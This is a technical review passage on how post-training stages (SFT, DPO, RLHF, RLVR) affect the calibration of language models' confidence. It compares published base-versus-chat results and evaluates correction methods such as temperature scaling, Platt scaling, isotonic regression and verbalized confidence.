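$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

Temperature scaling also raises every probability to the same power, so here RLHF only lowers the temperature, from 1 to $\beta/(\beta + c)$. If $c$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the power is 2, and probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Dividing the trained model's raw scores by 2 restores the original probabilities. This correction is exact for one-token answers such as option letters but approximate for longer answers, because the temperature applies to each token separately.

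With any other reward, apart from a constant added to every answer to the same question, no single temperature can undo the change. Suppose the reference model is split 60/40 between two answers on each of two questions. On the first question, the top answer's reward is higher by 1, and its probability rises to 92%. On the second, both answers have the same reward, so their probabilities stay the same. A temperature of about 5.9 would return the 92% to 60%, but it would also lower the second question's 60% to 52%. If the other answer's reward had been higher by 1 on the second question, the top answer's probability would have fallen to 17%, and no temperature could make it the more likely answer again.

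RLVR can come close to pure sharpening. Consider a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, where it splits its probability 60/40 between two answers and its top answer is right 60% of the time. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, the top answer averages 0.6 and the other averages 0.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, training raises the top answer's probability to almost 99%. The average reward rises because sampling answers at 60/40 is right 52% of the time, while always giving the top answer is right 60% of the time. But the model has learned nothing about which of these questions it gets wrong. The same training turns a calibrated 90/10 split into practically 100/0. A temperature of 10 would bring the two top answers back to 61% and 86%, close to where they started.

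DPO ideally gives the same result as RLHF, but it depends on data that show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If three out of four labelers prefer the first answer, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap between the two. But many datasets contain only one verdict per pair. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so the model's confidence depends partly on when the developer stops training. This applies to every such pair, whether or not the model knows the relevant facts, so it can explain why probabilities become extreme but not why they would do so for wrong answers in particular.

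### Two early results that seem to conflict

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. It uses part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and takes the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. ECE rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tested. But OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, so the comparison shows only the combined effect of everything done between the pretrained and the finished model.

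Calibration also varies widely between models from the same developer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The two models differ in much more than post-training, so these figures cannot isolate its effect.

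*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined each stage separately and reached a different conclusion. Starting with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, it measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. SFT generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data usually worsened it further. Reinforcement learning after SFT changed ECE very little, even after three passes.

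The harm from SFT depended on the data. Zhu and colleagues compared equally large samples from Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote. Alpaca harmed calibration more. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass through the data, but its calibration then got worse. They suspect that Alpaca's examples are too similar to one another, and they show that its responses cluster more tightly by meaning than OpenAssistant's.

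SFT can damage calibration even though it uses the same loss as pretraining, probably because it repeats a small dataset. Each prompt comes with one answer, so the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model assigns that answer a probability of 100%. The model has to rely on general patterns the first time it trains on a prompt, but by the third time it can begin to memorize the answer. The extra confidence may carry over to new questions where it isn't justified.

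The conflict with the GPT-4 results is smaller than it looks. OpenAI compared the model before and after all of post-training, so SFT could account for some or even most of the increase in calibration error. Zhu and colleagues began reinforcement learning with a model that had been fine-tuned on Alpaca for three epochs. That model was already poorly calibrated, so reinforcement learning had less room to make it worse.

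The experiment also used LoRA for reinforcement learning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, additional passes of SFT often changed ECE by only about 0.001, so the small effect of reinforcement learning may be due to LoRA and not to the kind of reward. The reward model also learned from rankings by GPT-4, so strictly speaking the experiment involved no human feedback.

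The choice of confidence signal could explain some differences, because two of the three tasks involve continuing a text rather than answering a question. But both papers used option letters on MMLU, so their disagreement there must have another cause.

### The same comparison with sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on whole answers instead of single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped the ones that gave the same final answer. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on open and commercial model families, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

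Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Zhu and colleagues had found that larger base models were better calibrated, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens, and the differences on ordinary text were small. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence.

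Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues found almost the reverse, with SFT harming calibration and the next stage adding little further harm. The two experiments used different SFT data, and Nakkiran and colleagues applied full DPO, while Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with LoRA. It seems that SFT can be fairly harmless, and that preference training can seriously harm calibration when the model is still well calibrated beforehand.

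### Five base models and their chat versions

Huang and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of base models and their chat versions on factual questions. They tested five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model generated its answer by picking the most likely token at each step. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

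Huang and colleagues focus on wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more, because a system that sends uncertain answers to a human would let these through. The last column below follows from their counts of right and wrong answers at that level. Each cell gives the base model's value, then the chat model's.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers at 95%+ | Share right at 95%+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
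| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

The chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors (wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence) as the base models. These factors are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors, and partly because the chat models gave two to four times as many answers at this confidence level, right and wrong. The error rate is easier to interpret. At this level, the base models were wrong about 3% or 4% of the time, compared with between 11% and 26% for the chat models.

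The chat models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate than the base models, which accounts for some of the increase in ECE. Assuming the chat models are overconfident at every confidence level, giving them the base models' accuracy without changing their confidence would lower ECE from 0.378 to 0.271 for Mistral-7B and from 0.262 to 0.165 for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the five pairs, lower accuracy explains about a fifth to two fifths of the increase.

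However, the paper's tables are inconsistent about accuracy. In the appendix's breakdown by dataset, the chat models are 9 to 15 points *more* accurate than the base models. Mistral-7B's accuracy on PopQA, for example, rises from 28.5% to 38.2%, while its ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.312. If the appendix is right, lower accuracy explains none of the increase in ECE. The counts of confident errors also differ. For Qwen3-8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 in the main table and from 92 to 924 in the appendix. Both tables show increases of 10 to 35 times, but for different models. Both tables support the overall finding that the chat models are much more overconfident, but the figures for individual models are less reliable.

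Huang and colleagues had two annotators check 500 of the confident errors, and 493 were real mistakes. This is good evidence that grading mistakes don't explain the confident errors. The check doesn't show whether the automatic grader rejected correct answers at lower confidence, which would affect both accuracy and ECE.

### How much comes from the prompt

The base models saw an instruction and two example questions with short answers. The chat models saw the question inside a chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. The prompt can change token-probability confidence dramatically, as Kim and Kang found, so some of the difference might come from the template and not from training. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested three chat models without their templates, and counted the wrong answers at 95% confidence or more:

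| Model | Base | Chat, with template | Chat, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the chat models still made 13.7, 6.0 and 4.1 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out the 13.7 for Mistral-7B. So training had an effect that does not depend on the template.

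Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in confident errors for Mistral-7B, 85% for Llama-3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-8B. Most of the increase depended on the template in two of the three models, so the counts only weakly support Huang and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence.

The test isn't fully controlled either. Huang and colleagues say the prompts without a template are identical to the base models' prompts, but the versions printed in the appendix leave out the instruction and the two examples. A chat model without examples is more likely to answer in a full sentence, which changes the geometric mean. A cleaner test would give both models the same examples and markup.

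### From base model to SFT, DPO and RLVR

Huang and colleagues also followed the *Tulu 3* models, which start from Llama-3.1-8B and have a public version after each stage. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length has little influence on the comparison. The last column shows entropy, which is lower when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible first tokens.

| Stage | Wrong answers at 95%+ | Share right at 95%+ | First-token entropy |
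|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

Every stage made highly confident answers less reliable. SFT and DPO each lowered the share of these answers that were right by about 4 points, and RLVR lowered it by another 2. On this evidence, neither SFT nor preference training alone caused the decline. RLVR may have had a smaller effect because it came last, after the other two stages had already concentrated the probabilities. Testing the *Olmo 3* variant without SFT or DPO could show whether this is the reason.

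A second series, based on Mistral-7B, shows that answer length can distort the count of confident errors. At a 95% threshold, the base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13 and the DPO model 655. But the SFT model's answers were about 10 to 12 tokens long, compared with 3 for the base model. Ordinary words in a sentence, such as "The" or "official", have plausible alternatives, which lowers the geometric mean even if the model is sure of the fact. At an 80% threshold, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

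Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy to avoid this problem. In the Mistral series, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But if a model answers in sentences, its first token is often a word like "The", and the entropy then reflects confidence in that word rather than in a fact. First-token entropy is more informative for the *Tulu 3* models, whose short answers usually begin with the name.

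Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about DPO by varying only the amount of training. As a stress test, they trained a Mistral-7B model with standard DPO for ten passes. Between the first and tenth pass, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The fall in accuracy can account for a little over a third of the increase in ECE, and the rest reflects higher confidence. This fits the argument that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, which is why they propose limiting the gap.

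The model's internal states still contained information about which answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of individual layers to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each, all with at least 95% confidence. In one of the last layers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.809 for the base model and 0.804 after ten passes of DPO. At least in this experiment, DPO made the output probabilities less reliable but left the internal information almost intact, so a correction may be able to recover some of it.

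### What is unknown about the strongest models

Outsiders cannot repeat these comparisons on the strongest current models because the developers do not release the base versions. The largest model that Huang and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters. Among the Qwen3 models, the relative increase in confident errors on PopQA was about the same at 8 and 14 billion, but that range is far too narrow to predict the effect in a frontier model. GPT-4's ECE rose by only 0.067, compared with 0.24 to 0.36 for the five open pairs in the main table. Model size, training, or the difference between multiple-choice and open questions could explain the gap.

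Even the direction of the error may differ. Many of the strongest models write out their reasoning before answering, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect likelihood training to stop producing calibration in this case. In their tests, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of them. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones.

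The evidence on RLHF in the strict sense is thinner still. GPT-4 is the only model here whose developer published calibration results from before and after post-training that included RLHF, and those results don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other stages. Most of the evidence about individual stages concerns SFT, DPO, RLVR or rewards based on another model's judgments.

These studies also measured token probabilities or agreement between samples, not verbalized confidence. RLHF may affect verbalized confidence differently if people prefer answers that sound certain. An outside evaluator can measure how well calibrated a finished commercial model's verbalized confidence is, but cannot tell how much of the error came from post-training.

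## Correcting confidence without retraining the model

A developer can get better confidence estimates from a finished chat model without changing its weights, either by adjusting a confidence number the model already produces or by prompting the model for a different one. Adjusting usually requires some answers whose correctness is known. The final test of the correction has to use other answers, because a correction tends to look better on the data used to fit it.

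### Temperature scaling

For a multiple-choice question, a model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) established the method for neural networks. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a higher one flattens the probabilities. The most probable option stays the same at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change. To choose $T$, the developer takes held-out questions with known answers and finds the value that minimizes the average of $-\log p(T)$, where $p(T)$ is the probability the model gives the right option at temperature $T$.

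Suppose every question has two options. On 100 held-out questions the model assigns 95% probability to its answer and gets 80 right, and on another 100 it assigns 70% and gets 60 right. The average loss is 0.668 at $T = 1$, 0.587 at $T = 2.1$ and 0.595 at $T = 3$. The best temperature is about 2.1, which lowers 95% to 80% and 70% to 60%. This example favors the method because one temperature corrects both groups. If the model had got 70 right in the second group, that group would have needed no correction, and a temperature of 2.1 would have made it underconfident by 10 points.

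Many chat models also have a temperature setting that users adjust by hand to make the text more or less varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this setting from a calibration temperature. The user's setting changes which words the model samples, while a calibration temperature comes from labelled data and can be applied when computing confidence without affecting sampling.

Verbalized confidence comes without raw scores, but "right" and "wrong" can serve as the two options. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) derives the corrected value for a stated confidence $c$:

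$$c_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $T = 2$, a stated 90% becomes 75%. A stated 100% stays at 100% whatever the temperature, because its odds are infinite, so an evaluator has to cap such values first.

### One temperature for an RLHF model

Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's calibration at first looked very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. One would expect this result if RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities, since a temperature can undo that kind of change. Kadavath and colleagues describe the test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

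The temperature also has to come from suitable data. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three aligned with DPO and one, by the paper's account, with RLHF. The test questions came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. They fitted one temperature on questions from the same benchmarks and another on Alpaca, the general instruction data described earlier. The table gives the ECE:

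| Model | No correction | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Adjusting confidence with a single number, fitted on questions similar to the test questions, brought every model's calibration error below 0.06. When the number was fitted on Alpaca instead, two of the four models were calibrated worse than with no correction.

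When labels are not available for a task, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model's confidence as the target instead, since base models are often well calibrated. But the base and chat models sometimes choose different answers. On those questions the base model's confidence is lower than the chat model's accuracy, so matching it gives too high a temperature. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where the two models agree.

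*DiCal* (2026) reports that this method lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 10.8% to 7.8%, and that its own refinement, which also needs no labels, lowered it to 2.9%. The gains were smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same paper, where the first method lowered ECE from 11.3% to 11.0% and the refinement lowered it to 9.2%. Both methods need the base model, which rules out most commercial systems. *Thermometer* (2024) doesn't need the base model. It trains a small network on many labelled tasks to predict a temperature for a new task from its questions, but the network still reads the model's internal features.

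### A temperature for every token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that a single temperature fitted on whole responses is a poor compromise, because a long answer contains many words that need no correction and a few that state the fact. Their method adds one transformer layer, which takes the model's last hidden state as input and predicts a separate temperature for each token.

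They train this layer on GPT-4's responses to the Alpaca instructions, leaving the model itself frozen. If the model's top choice matches the next token in the response, the loss rewards a high probability for that token. If it doesn't match, the loss pulls the probabilities toward a uniform distribution. This second part matters. With ordinary cross-entropy, the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU was 0.226, compared with 0.125 for the full method. The results for that model, which had been through RLHF, were:

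| Benchmark | ECE, no correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

The layer's training data included no questions from these benchmarks, so the correction carried over to new tasks. But the single temperature was also fitted on general text, and Jin and colleagues found such temperatures unreliable. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adaptive scaling would beat a temperature fitted on the benchmark itself.

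Adaptive scaling looks weaker by Brier score than by ECE. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B-Chat was right 32.2% of the time, so reporting 32.2% confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.218. Adaptive scaling scored a worse 0.264. For the 13-billion-parameter version on TriviaQA, adaptive scaling had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185). Using different temperatures for different tokens can improve or worsen how answers are ranked by confidence, but Xie, Chen and colleagues do not report AUROC, which measures the quality of that ranking.

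### Fitting temperature during fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues conclude from the failures on new data that the model itself should change, so that one correction suits many tasks. Their method, CALM, gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and shift $l_y$:

$$f(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(z_y/\tau_y + l_y\right)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the temperatures and shifts to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which needs no labels. The second trains the weights to fit the training data with those settings, so that the model doesn't become unsure of everything.

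After training on Alpaca, CALM lowered the ECE of all four models on the multiple-choice questions. Llama's ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105, and Mistral's from 0.335 to 0.082, but Mistral's accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Llama lost an average of 5.8 points across five other benchmarks. When the training questions matched the test, plain temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM on every model, with 0.022 against 0.175 for Llama. A developer with a few hundred graded answers from the right task has little reason to retrain a model to improve calibration.

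### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling applies a two-parameter curve to a confidence $c$:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

The developer fits $a$ and $b$ to graded answers by logistic regression. With $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$, the formula is temperature scaling for a single stated confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that the formula leaves a calibrated input unchanged, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. When graded answers are scarce, the paper splits them into ten parts and corrects the confidences in each part with a curve fitted to the other nine.

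The shift $b$ is important for weak models. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 30% of the time. Raising the temperature moves 90% toward 50% but never below it, so the error stays above 20 points. Platt scaling can lower the confidence to 30%.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using 200 graded questions per benchmark for fitting. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was the highest value allowed. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge correctly. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to only 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Temperature scaling can't bring a single stated confidence from above 50% to below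 it, but when the model gives probabilities for four options, a high temperature can bring the top one down to 25%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve relating confidence to accuracy never falls. It sorts answers by confidence and merges neighboring groups whenever the more confident group is less accurate. If equal numbers of answers at 70%, 80% and 90% confidence are right 50%, 70% and 60% of the time, the last two groups merge, and both get a corrected confidence of 65%. Because the method assumes so little about the curve, it can overfit when a group is tiny.

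Platt scaling and isotonic regression often perform about equally well. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), switching between them changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most on grade-school mathematics and harder variants of it. For Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest set, it lowered ECE from 0.622 to 0.064.

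Ma and colleagues found that just 50 graded answers helped substantially, though more on hard questions than on easy ones. A model that is right 96% of the time makes about two mistakes in 50 answers, which is very little evidence of how confident it is when it is wrong.

### Better calibration, same ranking

A strictly increasing map changes the confidence values but keeps their order, so AUROC stays the same, and a person with time to check 50 answers would still choose the same 50.

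In Shen's experiments, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B on ARC-Challenge from 0.497 to 0.022. The model's AUROC was 0.522, barely better than chance, and its accuracy was 33.7%. The corrected confidence must therefore be close to 34% for nearly every answer, which matches the model's overall accuracy but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Shen also tested which models could answer some questions without human review, with statistical assurance that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only 3 of the 22 combinations met that limit, and none met a limit of 10%.

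*Pinocchio* (2026) describes the same limit for a separate model trained to estimate other models' confidence. On subjects missing from its training data, Platt scaling with about 100 graded answers reduced this model's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but did not restore its lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The rule that AUROC stays the same has exceptions, which papers sometimes overlook. Isotonic regression creates ties, and in Shen's study it reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. Platt scaling preserves the order only if $a$ is positive, which it was in all 22 of Shen's fits. But Ma and colleagues report a fit with $a = -0.30$ for Qwen3-4B on a set of easy problems, which reversed the ranking even though ECE improved from 0.058 to 0.032.

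Temperature scaling can also change how questions rank by confidence when they have more than two options. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) points out that the scaled confidence depends on all the option probabilities, not just the highest. Suppose a model gives the options of one question 60%, 40%, 0% and 0%, and those of another 64%, 12%, 12% and 12%. At $T = 2$ the top options become 55% and 43%, so the first question now has the higher confidence. Researchers who apply temperature scaling to option probabilities should therefore measure AUROC again afterward.

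### Using a correction on another task or model

The best temperature depends heavily on the questions. For Qwen2.5-7B's verbalized confidence, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. A temperature of 8.94 turns a stated 90% into 56%, which would be far too low on ARC-Challenge, where the model was right 88% of the time. Across the 14 model-benchmark combinations where temperature scaling was feasible, one shared temperature left an average ECE of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each benchmark only reduced it to 0.155, while using one for each model on each benchmark reduced it to 0.072.

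Ma and colleagues found that a correction fitted on one dataset can work on another but fail in the reverse direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, a temperature fitted on an easier set of mathematics problems lowered ECE on a harder set by 0.083, but one fitted on the harder set raised ECE on the easier set by 0.213.

Using one model's correction on another was riskier still. On the easier set, the best temperature was 3.90 for Qwen3-4B and 1.82 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using Qwen's temperature on Llama raised ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. Llama's accuracy on these problems was also 82.4%, so the corrected confidence must have been close to zero almost everywhere. This is plausible because the temperature applied to the model's whole vocabulary, and a high temperature spreads probability over many thousands of tokens.

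### Asking for confidence

All of these corrections start from an existing confidence score. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked whether RLHF models could state a better one. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ, and on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

With the simplest prompt, the model gave one guess and the probability that it was correct. With others, it gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability was used. Some prompts had the model answer first and give the probability in a second turn, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With another set, the model chose a phrase such as "almost certain", which was converted to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the phrase's measured accuracy on held-out questions.

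Each cell in the table gives the ECE for three methods, first using the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, then verbalized confidence with one guess, and then verbalized confidence with four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
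| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

The paper is best known for finding that verbalized confidence often halves ECE. It did so in only 3 of the 15 cases with one guess, all of them on TriviaQA, and in 8 with four guesses. Considering several answers probably makes a model less sure of the first one. Step-by-step reasoning did not help. GPT-3.5's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.110 with it and 0.068 with the simplest prompt.

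The comparison is also narrower than many later citations suggest. The baseline is agreement among ten samples, which approximates the model's probability for an answer but differs from a token probability read directly. Tian and colleagues also found that the ranking of answers by confidence hardly improved, which they measured by how accuracy changes as the least confident answers are dropped. On SciQ, switching from sampling to four guesses moved GPT-4's score from 0.820 to 0.815 and Claude 1's from 0.786 to 0.667. A different prompt can also change the answers, so part of any change in the results may come from accuracy.

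### Newer tests of verbalized confidence

Kim and Kang used Tian's one-guess prompt on five newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and got the opposite result, with token probabilities outperforming verbalized confidence. Averaged over their 20 settings, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.433 and an AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities, measured after the prompt that had produced the answer, had an ECE of 0.308 and an AUROC of 0.757. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of about this size state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, which is a likely reason for the result.

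Larger models' Brier scores vary widely. Among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. The Gemini model was right 82.7% of the time, and reporting that confidence for every answer would have scored 0.143, worse than its actual score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence each time. The test has only 200 questions, many of them designed to be unanswerable or to invite overconfidence, so the ranking may not hold on other tests.

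Some recent models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on question answering and found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on almost every answer but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

The newest models also usually reason at length before they answer, which may improve their stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. They report that the reasoning models had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA, against 0.129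 for the ordinary chat version. Accuracy was almost the same, 72.7% against 71.8%, so it can't explain the lower ECE.

The count of 33 needs some caution because the paper's two main tables give identical values for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, in all 16 columns. One set is probably a copying error. This doesn't affect the other comparisons, but it rules out the clearest one, between Qwen3 with thinking on and off.

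More reasoning does not keep improving calibration. In results from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that longer thinking made models more overconfident about climate science statements. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ECE rose between low and high effort, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This last result is weaker evidence because it covers only questions that the model got wrong at every level of effort, where any rise in confidence counts as an error even if the same rise would have been justified on the other questions.

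Researchers have also not settled whether to ask reasoning models for their confidence or read it from token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that verbalized confidence had a higher AUROC in 4 of 7 tests of reasoning models, whereas token probabilities had consistently scored higher for ordinary models. The paper suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its reasoning, so the tokens of its final answer may all look nearly certain. Tian's result therefore holds only for some models, and a developer should test both signals on the model they plan to use.

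### Asking the model to judge its answer

To compute self-judgment, or P(True), an evaluator asks the model whether its own answer is correct, then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The result can hide how unlikely the model was to give either response. A model that gives "yes" 0.6% and "no" 0.2% gets the same 75% as one that gives them 60% and 20%, although the first puts 99.2% of its probability on other responses. An evaluator should therefore report the combined probability as well.

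Asking the model whether its own answer is correct requires next-token probabilities and one more pass through the model, but no labels. Kadavath and colleagues needed worked examples in the prompt to get good calibration, but these examples had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgment on short-answer questions, but helped much less on code and mathematics problems that need long answers.

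Ma and colleagues compared self-judgment with token probabilities on mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B on the easier set, ECE was 0.097 with self-judgment and 0.166 with the average probability of the answer's tokens. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the two methods were about equal, at 0.315 and 0.304. The average probability of all the tokens in the response, including the reasoning, was better calibrated than that of the answer tokens alone in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. This method needs no second prompt, and its ECE on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.053.

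Self-judgment takes a lot of compute for long responses if the model has to reread its whole answer. Ma and colleagues added the self-judgment question directly to the end of the original response, which reduced the number of tokens to process by 88% with similar calibration.

The main weakness is that the model judges its own answers, so if it has learned a misconception, it will probably rate that misconception as correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge answers from smaller models more easily than their own. Kim and Kang cite a finding that a chat model's confidence in an answer falls when the prompt presents that answer as the user's. A later correction can lower the average confidence, but it can't identify which answers the model wrongly rated as correct.

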